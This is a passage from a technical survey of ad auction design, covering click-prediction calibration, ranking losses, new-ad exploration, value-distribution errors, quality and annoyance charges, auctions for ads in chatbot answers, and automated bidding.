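| 0.74 or 0.76, coordinated between the ads | 0.862 | 0.875 |

With exact predictions, an ad with a click probability of 1 pays only $0.50 per click when its rival's probability is 0.5. With a constant prediction, the price is always $1 per click, but a worse ad beats a better one a quarter of the time. The coordinated predictions avoid both problems. If the click probabilities differ, the platform predicts 0.76 for the better ad and 0.74 for the other, so the better ad wins and pays $0.97 per click. If both probabilities are 1, the platform nearly always predicts 0.74 for both ads, and if both are 0.5, it nearly always predicts 0.76 for both.

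Those last two assignments are backwards, but they make the predictions calibrated. Of the ads with a prediction of 0.76, 52 percent have a click probability of 1 and 48 percent have 0.5, so their average click probability is 0.76. The platform can bring revenue as close to 0.875 as it likes by moving the two predictions closer together. Bergemann and colleagues prove that revenue can get arbitrarily close to the maximum welfare whenever the ads are symmetric in this way.

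With two advertisers, better predictions can raise revenue only if they are coordinated. If one ad's prediction carries no information about the other's click probability, no calibrated predictor earns more than one that always predicts each ad's average click probability. With three advertisers, partly informative predictions can raise revenue even without coordination. In an example where each ad has a click probability of 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, exact predictions earn 7/27 and constant predictions earn 9/27, while a predictor that identifies only some of the ads with click probability 0 earns 3/8.

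These results are consistent with the theorem that refining predictions never hurts, which applies to an auction designed to maximize the platform's objective. A platform that knows both values are $1 could use exact predictions, set a per-click reserve of $1 and earn the full 0.875. Coarse predictions substitute for a reserve price and are useful mainly to a platform that can't change its auction rules. They also leave advertisers with almost no profit.

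### Calibration among the ads that win

Predictions can be right on average over all candidate ads and still be too high on average for the ads that appear. Suppose two ads with equal bids both have a true click probability of 0.05, and the platform independently estimates each at 0.04 or 0.06 with equal chances. The ad with the higher estimate wins, so the winner's estimate averages 0.055, which is 10 percent too high. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) calls this maximization bias and corrects for it by adjusting predictions according to their variance, without making the ranking worse.

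A platform might instead recalibrate, by replacing each prediction with the click rate it observes for ads that had that prediction. McMahan and Muralidharan (2012), in *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms*, show that this can fail even with unlimited data, because a new prediction changes which ads appear. They give an example in which two ads have the same raw prediction and the platform shows every ad whose bid times prediction is at least $1:

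| Ad | Bid | True click probability | Smallest prediction at which it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 2 | $2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

If the platform predicts a click rate of 0.4, only ad 1 appears, and its actual click rate is 0.7. If the platform corrects its prediction to 0.7, ad 2 appears as well, and the average click rate drops to 0.4. The platform switches between these predictions forever, and no prediction that leads to an ad being shown is calibrated.

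A calibrated prediction can also give a worse result than an uncalibrated one. In another of their examples, one ad has a bid of $2 and a click probability of 0.5, 100 ads have bids of $1.90 and always get a click, and 100 ads have bids of $1.80 and never get one. All the ads have the same raw prediction, and showing an ad costs $1. If the prediction is adjusted to 0.5, only the first ad is shown. The prediction then matches the click rate exactly, but the total value after costs is zero. Adjusting it to 0.54 adds the 100 ads that always get a click and raises the value to $90, although the prediction is then far below the observed click rate of nearly 1.

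Calibration and welfare can also conflict with a single slot and no threshold. McMahan and Muralidharan construct a case where the best ranking requires different predictions for two groups of ads, even though users always click the ads shown from both groups. In general, finding the welfare-maximizing predictions for a single slot is NP-hard, even if the platform knows the true click probabilities.

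In all these examples, bids or queries contain information about clicks that the prediction has missed. If they contain none, the average click rate of all candidates with a given raw prediction is both calibrated and welfare-maximizing. A platform that shows every ad above a threshold needs only a weaker condition, that bids add no information on average over queries. McMahan and Muralidharan consider these conditions strong but not unrealistic, since a good predictor already uses the query and the ad. They suggest testing the conditions by randomly changing the mix of ads shown.

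Evidence from Microsoft's ad platform suggests that the problem is large in practice, at least for one kind of score. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examined predictions of whether an ad is relevant to a query by fixed criteria. Relevance labels don't depend on whether an ad appeared, so the researchers could check calibration at every stage. In two regions, the average error was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points when the model scored the ads. Among the ads that passed the platform's filters and reached the auction, it was 7.8 and 8.1 points, although the scores had not changed. Almost all of the increase came from ads that passed the filters but were less relevant than others with similar scores.

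Somani and colleagues therefore fitted a correction to about 500,000 labelled ads that had reached the auction, and tested it for 20 days on 5 percent of searches. The prediction error before the auction fell by 60 and 71 percent in the two regions. The platform showed 3.1 and 9.2 percent fewer ads, click-through rates rose by 1.0 and 2.0 percent, and revenue did not change significantly. If the click-through rate is measured per ad shown, total clicks fell by about 2 and 7 percent. The correction changes which ads survive, so the platform has to refit it regularly, for the reason McMahan and Muralidharan gave.

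### Training a predictor to order ads

Platforms usually train a click predictor to make its probabilities fit the observed clicks. This counts an error that changes the winner the same as one that changes nothing. Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Ranking Losses of Click-Through Rates Prediction for Welfare Maximization*, propose a training loss that measures the cost of a wrong order. Write ŵ for the prediction and y for the outcome, 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. For every pair of ads i and j in an auction where bᵢŵᵢ ≤ bⱼŵⱼ, so that the predictor places j ahead, the loss includes

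bᵢyᵢ − bⱼyⱼ.

Averaged over clicks, this is the true value of showing i minus that of showing j. The loss falls when a pair is ordered correctly and rises when it isn't.

This gives the welfare guarantee for one slot. The welfare lost by using predictions instead of the true click probabilities is at most half the amount by which the average loss exceeds its minimum. In the example with ads A and B, the wrong order gives an average loss of 0.01 and the right order gives −0.01. Half the difference is 0.01, which is exactly the welfare lost by showing A. With many ads the bound is looser, because it also counts mistakes in ordering ads that had no chance of winning.

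The method works because it weights each comparison between two ads by the difference in the money they bring in. A simpler method would compare single showings and train the predictor to rank an ad higher if it brought in more by any amount. Suppose one ad has a bid of $10 and a click probability of 0.05, and another has a bid of $0.50 and a click probability of 0.9. The first is worth more per showing, $0.50 against $0.45, but the second brings in more in about 86 percent of comparisons, so the simpler method would favor it. Weighting by the difference corrects this because the rare click on the first ad counts for $10.

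Ranking the ads correctly is enough to secure welfare, but revenue also depends on the predicted click probabilities themselves. Suppose two advertisers each bid $1 and their ads have true click probabilities of 0.10 and 0.06. The winner should pay $0.60 per click. If the predictions are 0.10 and 0.09, the ranking is still correct but the winner pays $0.90, and if they are 0.10 and 0.01, the winner pays $0.10. Lyu and colleagues therefore add to their ranking loss a standard loss that only the true click probabilities minimize. They also smooth the ranking loss so that a neural network can learn from it, and in one version they replace the noisy clicks with the predictions of a previously trained model.

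On a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, the new loss raised welfare by 1.2 percent over standard training, and by 1.5 percent with the previously trained model. The data contain only winning ads, without their bids or the auctions they came from. The researchers generated artificial bids and treated random batches of ads as auctions, so the gain on a real platform could be quite different.

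Bounds that depend only on the size of the prediction errors, and not on whether the errors change the order of the ads, tend to be looser. For ads in an AI assistant's answer, Liu and colleagues prove that errors in predicted click probabilities change average welfare, for given bids, by at most half of their bound on what an advertiser can gain by lying. With four ads, values up to $10 and errors up to 0.01, this welfare bound is $0.40 per answer, even if the errors leave the order unchanged.

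### Predictions for new ads

For an ad that has never appeared, the platform has to start with a guess at the click rate. A high guess makes the ad more likely to win, which produces data about it. A high guess also raises the winner's price whenever the new ad comes second.

Rashid and colleagues measured both effects with data from the app store described earlier. The store starts every new app with an estimated install rate of 0.1, but the median new app's true rate was 0.0013. The researchers used each advertiser's bids to estimate its value and six months of data to estimate its install rate. They then simulated a week of auctions for 1,800 keywords with starting estimates other than 0.1.

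Welfare was highest with a starting estimate of 0.002, which is still optimistic for a typical new app. Revenue was highest with 0.1, the top of the tested range. Compared with 0.002, this estimate raised revenue by about 32 percent and lowered welfare by about 5 percent. Most of the extra revenue came from auctions in which a new app finished second and pushed up the price for an established one. The effect was largest for keywords where the best ad was far ahead of the rest.

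The store's own method, Thompson sampling, draws each score at random from its current beliefs. Rashid and colleagues compared it with an upper confidence bound (UCB), which gives each ad the score

installs/(showings + 1) + ρ√(log(t + 1)/(showings + 1)),

where t counts the auctions for that keyword and ρ controls how much the platform explores. With ρ = 0.04, this earned about 25 percent more than the best version of Thompson sampling in the study, with slightly higher welfare. Both gave new apps 18 percent of showings.

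The bonus in the second term shrinks only when an ad appears, so the score of an ad that keeps losing stays inflated. After 10,000 auctions, an app that has appeared 100 times still has a bonus of 0.012, about nine times the median new app's true install rate. The extra revenue therefore comes largely from the losing ads' poorly calibrated scores, which act as a hidden reserve price for the winner.

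The simulations assume that advertisers keep bidding as before, but Rashid and colleagues also simulated very patient advertisers that let a new app win so that its score falls. Revenue still rose with the starting estimate, but it ended about 9 percent lower than without this behaviour. Rashid and colleagues did not model advertisers that leave because prices are too high.

### Errors in the value distribution

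The revenue term of the score also depends on an estimate of the distribution of advertisers' values, and overestimating those values can lose far more revenue than underestimating them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Strong Revenue (Non-)Monotonicity of Single-parameter Auctions* that for a lone advertiser, a price 1 percent too low costs at most 1 percent of revenue, while a price 1 percent too high can cost nearly all of it. If the advertiser's value is certain to be $1.00, a price of $0.99 earns $0.99 and a price of $1.01 earns nothing.

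The same pattern holds for smoother distributions. As shown earlier, a platform that believes values are uniform on [0, 1] when they are uniform on [0, 0.5] earns nothing from a lone advertiser. If it makes the opposite mistake, it asks for 0.25 and earns 0.1875, three quarters of the maximum.

With several advertisers, underestimating the values is still safe when up to k identical items are for sale. Myerson's auction for a distribution that is too low then earns at least the revenue expected under that distribution. The same holds for a page of slots, which amounts to a series of such sales. Under more complicated rules about which ads may appear together, the guarantee can fail, and the shortfall can be a fixed share of the maximum revenue. But Chen and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds approximately if the estimate is both low and close to the truth.

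A cautious platform can therefore adjust its estimate downward. *Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions* (2021) runs Myerson's auction on the lowest distribution consistent with the data. Chen and colleagues take a similar approach with a sample of values. They find that the sample size needed grows with the inverse square of the revenue error allowed, so halving the error takes about four times as much data. *Revenue Maximization with Imprecise Distribution* (2019) finds that the theoretically optimal reserve price is not robust to errors in the distribution.

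The shape of the estimated distribution also matters. Where the density f is small, a slight error in f causes a large change in (1 − F)/f, and therefore in the virtual value. *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026) studies auctions built on an estimated distribution common to all bidders. If that distribution is regular above the reserve, Myerson's auction is a second-price auction with a reserve and performs well despite errors in the estimate. If the distribution needs ironing, the auction can earn less than the estimate predicts.

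Even if a platform knows the correct distribution of each advertiser's value, it can lose revenue by misjudging how the values are related. *On Robustness to k-wise Independence of Optimal Bayesian Mechanisms* (2024) gives an example with n weak bidders, whose values lie between 1/n and 1, and one strong bidder, whose value lies between n and n². Myerson's auction earns at least about n on average if all the values are independent. If only every pair of values is independent, its revenue can stay below a constant however large n is, and checking advertisers two at a time would not reveal the problem.

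## What stands for the user: clicks, engagement and answer quality

So far, the platform's objective has accounted for users only through clicks, which can be a poor measure of what users get out of an ad. Suppose a misleading ad has a bid of $0.50 and a click probability of 0.10, and an honest ad has a bid of $1.30 and a click probability of 0.04. Ranking by b × w puts the honest ad first, with 5.2 cents against 5.0. If the platform adds a click weight of $0.20 to benefit users, the misleading ad moves into first place, with 7.0 cents against 6.0.

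*Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions* (Stourm and Bax, 2014) cites a similar finding from an analysis of Yahoo's mobile news stream, where the quarter of ads with the highest click-through rates had the largest proportion of highly offensive ads.

### Which measures fit the payment rule

A platform can replace clicks with another measure and still use Myerson payments if an ad's own bid doesn't affect the measure.

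It also helps if the measure is linear, meaning that a page's total is the sum of amounts that each depend on one ad and its slot. Otherwise the platform has to compare whole pages instead of scoring each ad separately.

| Measure | Term in the score | Linear | Independent of the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | γw | yes | yes |
| Long clicks | γw × share of clicks that are long | yes | yes, if the predictor doesn't use the bid |
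| Purchases | γw × share of clicks that lead to a purchase | yes | yes, on the same condition |
| Number of ads shown | −λ per ad | yes, but the cost is the same in every slot | yes |
| Annoyance | −z per ad | yes, if each ad annoys users separately | yes, if the estimate doesn't use the bid |
| Predicted quality | q | only if the platform rates ads one at a time | not always, because past bids can affect the training data |

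A long click is one after which the user stays on the advertiser's page for a while. If 10 percent of clicks on the misleading ad and 60 percent of clicks on the honest ad are long, a weight of $0.20 per long click gives the misleading ad a score of 5.2 cents and the honest ad a score of 5.7 cents, so the honest ad still ranks first.

*Collecting Charges for Ad Impact on User Experience for Different Price Types* (Bax, 2019) gives a general method for such terms. The platform sets a charge for any event that may follow from showing an ad, multiplies it by the event's probability, and applies the result to an event the advertiser pays for. Suppose the platform charges $0.50 for a click that the user abandons at once, and 90 percent of the clicks on an ad end that way. It subtracts $0.45 from the ad's bid per click before the auction and adds $0.45 to the price per click afterwards. A reward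 for long clicks or purchases is a negative charge.

Purchases are harder to fake than clicks. *NGA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a commercial platform for local services that wants both revenue and orders. One of the auctions tested ranks ads by wb plus a weight times the probability of an order, and charges GSP prices. But counting purchases leaves out users who found what they wanted without buying, and an advertiser's bid already reflects how often its clicks lead to sales.

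The number of ads shown needs different treatment, because an ad takes up the user's attention in any slot. Suppose ad A is worth 10 cents in the top slot and takes up 5 cents' worth of users' attention, while ad B is worth 8 cents and takes up 1 cent's worth. The second slot gets half the clicks of the first. If the platform sorts ads by the difference between these two values, B goes first and the page is worth 8 + 5 − 6 = 7 cents. With A first, the page is worth 10 + 4 − 6 = 8 cents. The ads take up the same attention in either order, so attention should influence which ads appear but not their order. Myerson payments still work, but the platform has to find the critical bids by comparing pages.

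### Charging for annoying ads

Many platforms ban the worst ads. Stourm and Bax object that if annoying ads are also effective, advertisers will make their ads as annoying as the platform allows. Abrams and Schwarz (2007), in *Ad auction design and user experience*, proposed instead charging advertisers for the harm their ads do to users, as a pollution tax charges polluters.

When there is one slot and advertisers bid per showing, the platform estimates a cost z for each ad, which is the future revenue it will lose because the ad drives users away. It subtracts z from each bid and gives the slot to the ad with the highest result. The winner pays the runner-up's adjusted bid plus its own z. This price is the critical bid for an additive score with a negative quality term, so advertisers do best by bidding their true value.

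Stourm and Bax illustrate this with ten simulated advertisers, of which three matter:

| Advertiser | Bid | Cost z | Adjusted bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.04 | 2.20 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 5.57 | 2.67 | 2.90 |
| 6 | 4.50 | −0.09 | 4.59 |

In an ordinary second-price auction, advertiser 1 wins and pays 5.57. The platform later loses 2.20, so it nets 3.37, and the advertiser's profit is 0.47. With the charge, advertiser 6 wins and pays 3.84 − 0.09 = 3.75. Its ad slightly benefits users, which brings the platform another 0.09 later, so the platform nets 3.84. The advertiser's profit is 0.75.

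The charge always raises the sum of the platform's long-run revenue and the winner's profit, but the winner's profit alone can fall. That profit is the gap between the two highest adjusted bids, so it depends on how spread out the adjusted bids are. In the model behind the example, annoyance is a quarter of the advertiser's value plus a random part. The standard deviation is 1 for bids and 1.25 for adjusted bids, so the average gap grows by about a quarter. Without the random part, every adjusted bid would be three quarters of the original, and the gap would shrink by a quarter. Stourm and Bax conclude that advertisers can gain on average if enough of them compete, and that more are needed when annoyance and effectiveness are more closely linked.

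Search advertisers usually pay per click, while an annoying ad does much of its harm to people who never click. Bax converts a cost of v per view (not the advertiser's value here) into v/w per click. With a further cost c for each click, the score is

w(b − c) − v,

and the price per click is the ordinary auction price of the adjusted bid plus c + v/w. A cost of 0.2 cents per view adds $0.20 to the price per click if w = 0.01 and $2.00 if w = 0.001. If the platform overestimates w, it collects too little for the harm.

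Estimating z is the difficult part. In *The Economic and Cognitive Costs of Annoying Display Advertisements*, Goldstein, Suri and colleagues used a field experiment to put a money value on it. According to Stourm and Bax's summary, annoying ads seemed to cost publishers more than platforms typically charged for showing them. If so, a correct charge would remove many of these ads.

### Quality terms on large platforms

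Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a score with a quality component. A help page from Instagram describes a "total value score" with three major factors, among them the advertiser's bid and the estimated action rate. The third is the ad's quality and relevance, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the formula as

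total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality.

The action depends on the advertiser's goal and can be a click or a purchase. If w is the probability of that action, the formula is the score wb + q from the earlier sections. The formula doesn't determine what the winner pays, so it can't show on its own that the auction is truthful. Google also uses quality for display ads. Its *About the Display Network ad auction* describes these ads as ranked by bids, campaign goals and quality score.

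Because Meta adds quality instead of multiplying by it, someone has to decide how much money a point of quality is worth. If that rate is wrong, the platform gives up too much or too little revenue for quality.

At Alibaba, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried learning the whole score instead of choosing its parts. In *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising*, they trained a neural network to produce a multiplier for each bid, to increase a weighted sum of measures such as revenue, clicks and sales. The multiplier can depend on the bid, so dividing the runner-up's score by it doesn't give the exact critical bid. They charge the result anyway, because they found that the multiplier barely changes with the bid and an exact calculation would take too long. Training penalizes scores that fall as the bid rises, but can't rule them out. Even with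 exact critical bids, their proof of truthfulness covers only auctions with one slot.

### Pages that mix ads and unpaid items

On a shopping site, an ad takes a slot that could have gone to an unpaid recommendation. The platform can compare the two directly if it scores both by their benefit to the user and adds the advertising value to the ad's score.

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *UGR*, describe such a system for a recommendation feed on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. It builds a list of four items from about a thousand candidates, one position at a time. At each position, a candidate's score is

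z + αwb,

where z now stands for how well the item suits the user and the items already chosen, w is the predicted click-through rate, and α converts money into score points. An unpaid item has no bid and gets z alone. If S is the best rival score, an ad's critical bid for that position is

(S − z)/(αw).

Suppose α is 10 points per yuan, the best rival is an unpaid item with a score of 3.0, and an ad has z = 2.4 and w = 0.05. The ad needs 0.6 more points to match the unpaid item, so its critical bid is 0.6/(10 × 0.05) = 1.20 yuan. This holds even if no other advertiser wants the position, so the unpaid item works as a reserve price. An ad with z = 3.1 would win the position even with a bid of zero, so its advertiser would pay nothing.

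This price is exact only for a single position when the earlier choices are fixed. The system keeps the four best partial lists at each step, and a separate model then picks one of the finished lists. So the lowest bid that wins a position may not be the lowest bid that keeps the ad on the page.

The system learns the recommendation score z from lists that users saw in the past, and some ads were on those lists because their advertisers had bid a lot. If z reflects those high bids, the platform counts the bid twice. An advertiser could also bid high now to get a better z and pay less later.

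To keep past bids out, Shao and colleagues train a small extra network alongside the main one and remove it when the system goes live. The extra network takes each ad's past bid times click-through rate and learns how much of the ad's exposure this product explains. The correlation between z and the ad's bid times click-through rate was 0.195 without the extra network and −0.313 with it. The separation may have gone too far, or the ads that earn the most may suit users less. Either way, training without the network made the rankings worse at predicting what users viewed and bought. In a live test of the whole system, transactions rose by 3.29 percent while advertising spending hardly changed.

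The unpaid items can also enter an auction designed for revenue. Suppose the platform maximizes revenue plus γ times user experience, where each item has a fixed user experience u per click. If we ignore differences in ad effects, the same derivation as before gives ads the score φ(v) + γu and unpaid items the score γu. With uniform values on [0, 1], γ = 0.5, u = 0.25 for an ad and u = 0.75 for the unpaid item it would replace, the ad can win the slot only if 2v − 1 + 0.125 ≥ 0.375. Its reserve is therefore 0.625, compared with about 0.44 if the slot would otherwise stay empty. Myerson payments make this auction exactly truthful.

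*A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as a baseline for a more flexible auction at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services platform. A store and a brand can share an ad on the platform, and each submits a bid. A neural network takes all ads and unpaid items together as input and outputs the page and the payments, so it can account for how items affect each other. Each payment is a fraction of the winner's bid, so advertisers never pay more than they bid.

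The network's auction is only approximately truthful. During training, the researchers search for an advertiser's most profitable lie and penalize the gain from it. They report that the remaining gain is below 0.001, where values range from 0 to 1 in most of the simulations. They argue that advertisers rarely find the most profitable lie, and that tolerating a little untruthfulness can raise revenue.

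On Meituan's data with four slots, the network's auction earned 12 percent more revenue than the baseline and scored 20 percent higher on user experience. The size of this advantage is hard to explain. The experiments measure user experience as a plain sum, and no truthful auction can beat an additive rule with the right distributions on both revenue and such a sum. Yet in a simulation with uniform bids, the baseline earned 64 percent less revenue than the network and was also worse for users. The baseline probably didn't fit the shared ads well, or the search missed some profitable lies, so the comparison is weak evidence against an additive score.

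Zheng and colleagues measure the gain from lying as a share of the advertiser's profit. It averages 11.4 percent for the additive order score with GSP prices and 2.9 percent for their neural network, which chooses among whole pages of ads and unpaid items. The network also earned 13 percent more revenue per thousand showings in a test on logged data. The 11.4 percent is not evidence against adding a purchase term, because advertisers can gain by lying under GSP with any score when there are several slots.

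### The worth of an answer without ads

In a chatbot, an ad can become part of the answer, so leaving it out gives the user a better answer. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, assign a monetary value to the ad-free answer and derive a reserve price from it.

In their auction, a language model writes the answer in segments, such as single sentences. Each segment draws on one source, either an ad or an ad-free text such as an encyclopedia article. Let qᵢ now be the relevance of ad i and q₀ that of the ad-free text, scaled so that all the relevances add up to 1. If a segment uses ad i, a user clicks the ad with probability Cqᵢ, where C is the same for all ads. A segment that uses the ad-free text is worth f(q₀), which increases with q₀.

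If the model picks sources in proportion to their relevance, the average welfare of a segment is

q₀f(q₀) + Σ qᵢ·Cqᵢvᵢ.

Since q₀ is 1 minus the relevance of all the ads, this equals

f(q₀) + Σ qᵢ(Cqᵢvᵢ − f(q₀)).

An ad raises welfare only if its term in the sum is positive, which means that its expected value to the advertiser must be at least the worth of the segment it displaces. The reserve price per click is therefore

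rᵢ = f(q₀)/(Cqᵢ).

Han and Dai write f̂ for f/C, so the reserve becomes f̂(q₀)/qᵢ. An ad half as relevant needs a bid twice as high. Unlike Myerson's reserve, this one doesn't depend on the distribution of values.

In their main experiment, a user asks what to visit on a trip to Hawaii. The ad-free text has a relevance of 0.80, and f̂(q₀) is 2q₀^0.8, or 1.67. The first sentence then has these reserves:

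| Ad | Bid | Relevance | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SunWing | 3 | 0.62 | 2.70 |
| TropicStay | 3 | 0.67 | 2.50 |
| WanderBite | 2 | 0.61 | 2.74 |
| NovaSkin | 2 | 0.49 | 3.41 |
| GridPower | 1 | 0.59 | 2.84 |

Only the airline SunWing and the lodging company TropicStay qualify. The theory requires relevance scores to add up to 1, but those in the experiment don't, so the choice of f̂ also has to account for that difference in scale.

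The derivation assumes that when the platform excludes an ad, the ad-free text takes over its share. In the actual auction, all remaining sources divide that share in proportion to their relevance, so the reserve can be too low. Suppose the ad-free text has a relevance of 0.5 and is worth 1.0 per segment, ad A has 0.3 and is worth 3.0, and ad B has 0.2 and is worth 1.2. B clears the reserve, and welfare with all three sources is 1.64. If the platform excludes B and rescales the other two shares, welfare rises to 1.75, because part of B's share goes to the more valuable ad A.

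### An allocation that stays close to relevance

After excluding the ads below their reserves, Han and Dai subtract from the value a penalty that grows as the probabilities of choosing the sources move away from their relevance. Without the penalty, the platform would always use the source with the highest value. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical.

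Write q̃ᵢ for the relevance of a source divided by the total for all remaining sources, and f̃ for f̂(q₀) divided by the same total. The best probabilities are then proportional to

- q̃ᵢ·exp(q̃ᵢbᵢ/τ) for each remaining ad
- q̃₀·exp(f̃/τ) for the ad-free text.

A high τ keeps the probabilities close to relevance, and a low τ gives almost all the probability to the source with the highest value. With τ = 1, as in the experiment, the ad-free text has 38 percent of the remaining relevance and a 35 percent chance of being used for the first sentence, while TropicStay goes from 32 to 35 percent and SunWing stays at 30 percent. Bids therefore have little influence once an ad has cleared its reserve.

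The probability xᵢ of using ad i is zero below its reserve and rises smoothly above it, so the allocation is monotone. The Myerson payment, before multiplying by the click probability Cqᵢ, is

bᵢxᵢ(bᵢ) − ∫ xᵢ(u) du, with u running from rᵢ to bᵢ,

which has the closed form

bᵢ(xᵢ(bᵢ) − 1) + rᵢ + (τ/q̃ᵢ)·ln(xᵢ(bᵢ)/xᵢ(rᵢ)).

Dividing by xᵢ(bᵢ) gives the price per click. For TropicStay it is 2.52, barely above the reserve of 2.50. The advertiser pays 2.50 for the 31 percent chance it would have had by bidding the reserve, and slightly more for the small increase from its higher bid.

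The guarantee covers one segment at a time. In one version of the auction, an ad that wins a sentence can't appear in later ones, so an advertiser might prefer to lose the first sentence if it expects a lower price in the next. A third version avoids this by choosing all the ads for an answer at once and charging VCG payments.

Han and Dai compared their three versions with earlier auctions by MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi and colleagues, which always insert three ads into a three-sentence answer. The table gives averages over 100 runs, and the last column multiplies the two before it:

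| Auction | Revenue per ad | Ads per answer | Revenue per answer, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han–Dai, ads may repeat | 1.64 | 2.15 | 3.5 |
| Earlier, ads may repeat | 1.13 | 3.00 | 3.4 |
| Han–Dai, no repeats | 1.63 | 1.67 | 2.7 |
| Earlier, no repeats | 1.06 | 3.00 | 3.2 |
| Han–Dai, whole answer at once | 1.07 | 2.00 | 2.1 |
| Earlier, whole answer at once | 0.88 | 3.00 | 2.6 |

The new auctions earn more per ad, but two of the three earn less per answer because they show fewer ads. The gain per ad comes largely from the choice of f̂. For an ad at its reserve, the advertiser pays f̂(q₀) per showing in the table's units. That is 1.67 for the first sentence, about the same as the measured revenue per ad in the first and third rows.

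Answers from the new auctions were closer in meaning to answers without ads. One of the earlier auctions put an ad for NovaSkin, a skin-care brand, in the middle of the travel advice, while the new ones left it out. But this measure favors any auction that shows fewer ads and can't detect when an ad helps the user. No users took part. The auction also assumes that click rates are proportional to relevance. Han and Dai suggest learning f from users' behavior, which would test the most important number in the design.

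### Two thresholds in LERA

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LERA*, are more concerned with judging relevance well. Their auction scores ads in two stages, because asking a language model about every ad would take too long:

1. A language model summarizes the user's request in a few keywords. The platform measures how similar each ad's description is to them, multiplies the similarity by the bid, and keeps the K highest ads.
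2. The language model rates the remaining ads and an option to show no ad. The platform multiplies each rating by the bid, with a fixed bid of 1 for showing no ad, and picks the highest result.

The winner has to pass both stages, so its critical bid is the larger of two amounts. One is the best excluded ad's first-stage score divided by the winner's similarity. The other is the runner-up's second-stage score divided by the winner's rating.

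Suppose the winner bids $4, with a similarity of 0.8 and a rating of 0.5. The best excluded ad scored 1.6 in the first stage, and the runner-up scored 0.9 in the second. The thresholds are 1.6/0.8 = $2.00 and 0.9/0.5 = $1.80, so the winner pays $2.00. If the platform charged only the second threshold, an advertiser with a value of $1.90 could bid $2.10 to get through the first stage and then pay $1.80.

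Sun and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is optimal if the relevance scores don't depend on the advertiser's bid. The second-stage ratings depend on which ads are in the group, but as long as an ad stays in the group, its bid doesn't change which other ads are in it. The platform must also list the ads in an order that doesn't depend on the bids, in case the language model favors ads near the top. The proof also assumes that an advertiser's estimate of its value is right on average over the answers the model might write, and that the value of a click is unrelated to whether the user clicks.

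Both designs protect users by letting an ad-free answer compete. LERA gives the no-ad option a fixed bid of 1, so an ad beats it only if the ad's bid is at least the no-ad option's rating divided by the ad's rating. This is Han and Dai's reserve with f̂(q₀) = q₀. The fixed bid determines how much weight the platform gives to the answer's quality, and its effect depends on the currency. If bids are around 100 yen instead of 1 dollar, the no-ad option almost never wins.

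Among the ads that remain, LERA always shows the one with the highest score, so a slightly higher bid can decide the outcome, while in Han and Dai's auction it only shifts the probabilities. LERA charges a single critical bid, as in a second-price auction with a reserve, so calculating the payment requires no integral.

Better relevance scores seem to help in choosing suitable ads. In tests with 100 invented advertisers, ranking by text similarity alone, using the better of two similarity models, chose a suitable ad 63 percent of the time. Having a small language model rate all the ads raised this to 73 percent. The test requests included changes of intent and products the user had ruled out, which text similarity handles poorly.

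## Bidders with budgets, return targets and repeated auctions

Myerson payments make honest bidding best for an advertiser that wants to maximize value minus payment in the current auction. Many advertisers now use software that seeks as much value as possible across many auctions, within a budget or a required return. Such software may gain by bidding above value even if every auction is truthful. An advertiser that cares about value minus payment may also gain by bidding below value if the platform uses current bids to set future prices.

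### Automated bidding

In automated bidding, an advertiser states a goal and a limit, and software turns them into a bid for each query, using predicted clicks and sales. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes the main products. The oldest aims for the most clicks within a daily budget. A newer one aims for the most sales or sign-ups at an average cost below a stated target. More generally, the advertiser can set a return target τ, which requires its total value to be at least τ times its total payment. An advertiser with such a goal is called a value maximizer because it cares about payments only insofar as they count toward the limit.

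Suppose a click is worth $10 to an advertiser in each of two second-price auctions, where the highest rival bids are $4 and $14. The required return is 1, so the advertiser may not pay more in total than its clicks are worth.

| Bid in both auctions | Clicks won | Value | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | $10 | $4 | $6 |
| $15 | 2 | $20 | $18 | $2 |

An advertiser that maximizes profit bids $10, but a value maximizer bids $15 because the $6 it saves on the first click more than covers the $4 it overpays for the second.

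The best bid is the same multiple of value in every auction. With a Lagrange multiplier λ on the return requirement, a click worth v at price p adds v + λ(v − τp) to the objective, so it is worth buying if

p ≤ v(1 + λ)/(λτ).

In a truthful auction with one slot, a bid equal to the right-hand side wins exactly the clicks that meet this condition. In the example, λ = 2.5 gives a multiple of 1.4, at which the bidder can just afford the second click. For a profit maximizer with a budget, the same method gives a bid of v/(1 + λ), which is below value when the budget binds. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) notes that under VCG, a multiple of 1 always maximizes profit but is typically not optimal for a value maximizer with a return target.

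The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues gives some reasons why a business might ignore profit when bidding. Advertisers find it hard to put a money value on clicks, and a firm may give its marketing department a simple target instead of trusting it to weigh profit. The survey also cites work by Andres Perlroth and Aranyak Mehta showing that even a profit maximizer may prefer to state a target if the platform could change its auction rules after seeing the bids.

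### Misstating a budget

The software bids on the advertiser's behalf, but the advertiser can still lie to the software. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, give an example with two value maximizers and four queries, each sold in a second-price auction:

| Value to | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
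| Advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

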